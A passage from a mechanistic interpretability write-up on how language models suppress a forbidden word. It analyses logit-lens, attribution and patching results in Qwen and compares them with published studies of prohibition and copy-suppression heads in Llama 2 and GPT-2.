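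Rana then split the prompts by whether the model's answer contained the forbidden word when the model always picked the most likely token. In the top band, the answer contained the word for 438 prompts (failures) and avoided it for 465 (successes). Without the instruction, the word's probability in the logit lens followed a similar path in both groups. It stayed near zero through layer 21 (the layers run from 0 to 27) and then rose to 94 percent in one group and 93 percent in the other. With the instruction, the probability kept rising to 86 percent in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 22 percent.

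The 22 percent probably overstates the word's remaining probability, because the lens tracked only its first token, which other words can share. The probability of the complete word fell by 90 percentage points in the successes and by 19 in the failures.

### Which layers and blocks make the difference

Direct logit attribution showed a difference between failures and successes in both blocks of the last layer. On the top-band prompts with the instruction, the MLP block added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in the failures and 9.7 in the successes. The attention block subtracted 0.8 in the failures and 1.2 in the successes. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

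The last layer adds about 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit even when the model obeys. The model doesn't output the word because other tokens' logits increase more. Rana did not center these amounts or compare them with the amounts for a competing answer, so part of the gap between the two MLP figures may have no effect on the output.

Patching better shows where the suppression happens. On 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana copied the residual stream at the last position from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Copying at any layer up to 17 changed almost nothing, since the later layers could still read the instruction from earlier positions. In the successes, copying after layer 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 7 points. Copying after layer 26 raised it by 24 points, and after layer 27 by 38. The last figure is the full difference between the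 two runs, because no layers remain after layer 27. The last two layers can therefore supply most of the suppression even when the vector they receive at the last position comes from a run without the instruction.

In the failures, the same copying lowered the word's probability by up to 15 points, which suggests that the instruction had raised it. But Rana sampled equally from all five probability bands for this experiment, while 70 percent of all failures were in the top band. In that band, the instruction still lowered the word's probability, but not enough to keep the model from saying it.

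### Does naming the word raise its score?

Telling a model not to say a word might make it more likely to say it, because the instruction puts the word in the query, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In Rana's data, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27 percent of failures and 13 percent of successes, or about 16 percent of all prompts.

The difference between the two groups is partly circular, because a word that starts below 20 percent and ends up as the model's answer has almost certainly risen in probability. In these 62 failures, the probability rose by 41 points on average. In another 40 percent of all failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 10 points, but the model still answered with it. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes,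 so attention didn't predict the outcome. Rana didn't test instructions that rule out a word without naming it, so naming the word may not be what caused the rise.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) reported in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that most of the nine open models they tested became more likely to produce a word right after an instruction not to mention it. They measured this increase against the same instruction followed by a long stretch of filler text. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "do not", because a word that has just appeared is often more likely than one that appeared a thousand tokens ago, whether or not it was forbidden.

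Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads in Llama 3 8B. The largest effects, in both directions, came from the middle layers, and 15 to 20 heads typically accounted for at least 80 percent of the increase. Disabling a head captures both its direct and indirect effects, while direct attribution leaves out the indirect ones, so this result may be compatible with the late divergence in Qwen.

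A forbidden concept can remain detectable in the model without reaching the output. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B never used the forbidden terms when told not to mention them, but used them 10 percent of the time when the prompt left them out. Simple classifiers could still detect the concept in the residual stream, even when the prompt only described it, for example as a large white mammal in arctic regions. This doesn't show that the concept was raising any token's logit, and the experiments did not intervene on it.

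An intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the model needs some representation of a word to avoid it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the J-lens direction for "France" between 38 and 54 percent of the way through the network left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind had a clearly smaller effect. Between 75 and 92 percent of the way through, removing the direction for "France" made the word less likely under both questions. An earlier representation of "France" can therefore help lower the word's final logit.

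### How far a prohibition can move a logit

The best measure of how much forbidding a word lowers its odds comes from an older model family. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 chat models to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", while forbidding either the correct answer ("California") or another word (such as "Florida"). The two prompts differed only in the forbidden word. In the 7-billion-parameter model, forbidding the correct answer instead of another word cut the odds of that answer by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

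In logits, that is a drop of about 7 relative to all other tokens combined, enough to lower an answer's probability from 99.9 percent to just under 50. The outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in Pythia gave "the" an advantage of about 5 after almost any text. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but changing one word of the query can move a logit as much as a strong constant preference does.

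To also measure the token share of the forbidden words, someone would have to forbid the same word after many different questions, including some to which it is an unlikely answer.

Wang and colleagues also split the final residual stream into 1,057 components: the embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. To rank them, they swapped one component's output at a time. Let $r_i(q)$ be the output of component $i$, $q_c$ the prompt that forbids the correct answer, $q_n$ the one that forbids another word, and $\text{LO}$ the log odds of the correct answer. The effect of component $i$ is the average over prompt pairs of

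$$\text{LO}\Big(r_i(q_c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(q_n)\Big) - \text{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j(q_n)\Big)$$

Swapping the 35 components with the strongest suppressing effect, 28 attention heads and 7 MLP blocks, reproduced the average suppression of a real prohibition. Some of the other 1,022 components suppressed the answer further and others promoted it, but their effects roughly canceled out. It took 36 components in the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on model size, at least within this family and on this task.

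The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20 percent of their attention, while the remaining heads gave it under 1 percent. Rana averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, which could easily have hidden a few specialized heads like these. But the heads differed a lot, and Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how even one of them selects what to attend to.

The heads can also mistakenly suppress a word that the prompt doesn't forbid. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the 7-billion-parameter model completed the Golden Gate Bridge statement with "California" 96.3 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues described the assistant as "from California", this fell to 17.7 percent, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the output of the top suppressing head raised "California" to 37.3 percent, enough to put it first again. At least some of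 the suppression therefore happens because the expected answer appears in the prompt, whether or not the prompt forbids it.

### A head that lowers words the model is about to repeat

A simpler version of this behavior exists in GPT-2 Small, a model with no training in following instructions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, traced it to a single attention head in layer 10. Take the text "All's fair in love and":

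1. Earlier layers predict that the next token is "love", a word already in the text.
2. The head at "and" attends back to "love", because the prediction in the residual stream matches that earlier word.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", so the correct word, "war", becomes more likely.

The weights contain this rule for most of the vocabulary. In a simplified test in which the head attended to one token at a time, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most for 85 percent of the vocabulary. In a matching test of step 2, the head attended most strongly to the predicted token for 96 percent of the vocabulary.

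McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior the rule explains by keeping only the parts of the head's output that fit the three steps and replacing the rest with averages. On ordinary web text, this reduced version preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

Unlike a suppression neuron, which lowers the same set of tokens whenever it fires, this head can lower nearly any token. It lowers a token only if the token is in the text and earlier layers already favor it. A recipe that never mentions love, for example, doesn't meet the first condition for lowering "love". Because both conditions depend on the query, the head's contribution to any one token should be mostly query-specific, even though its rule never changes. This also makes the head one source of self-repair, because disabling the components that predict "love" removes the prediction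 that the head would otherwise lower.

McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of them in Pythia, but worked out the mechanism only in GPT-2 Small. The important heads in Llama 2 look related. They also tend to lower the logit of the token they attend to, and they attend more to the forbidden word when it is the expected answer. No one has shown that the Llama 2 heads work in the same three steps as those in GPT-2 Small.

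### When the right answer loses in the last layers

Late layers can also suppress a correct answer when the prompt doesn't forbid it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most of the models did little better than chance.

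Simple classifiers could still read the correct count from the residual stream at the word's last token, with over 80 percent accuracy in most layers, even when the model went on to answer incorrectly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information did not reach that position.

On about 100 prompts that each model got wrong, the researchers used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the second-to-last MLP block widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last attention block by 9 and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block.

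Datta, Marreddy and colleagues interpret this as suppression of the right answer, but the gap also widens if a layer only raises the wrong answer's logit. Qwen2.5 3B answered "1" to almost everything. Its last layers may simply favor "1" after any counting question, which would look like suppression when the count is 3 and like help when it is 1. Measuring only the wrong answers leaves out the questions where the count is 1. Among counting questions, a general preference for "1" would be a token share.

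A constant preference for one digit can't explain the answers from Llama 3.2 3B, which were spread almost evenly over the three digits. Something in the query must have determined which digit the model produced, though it usually wasn't the count.
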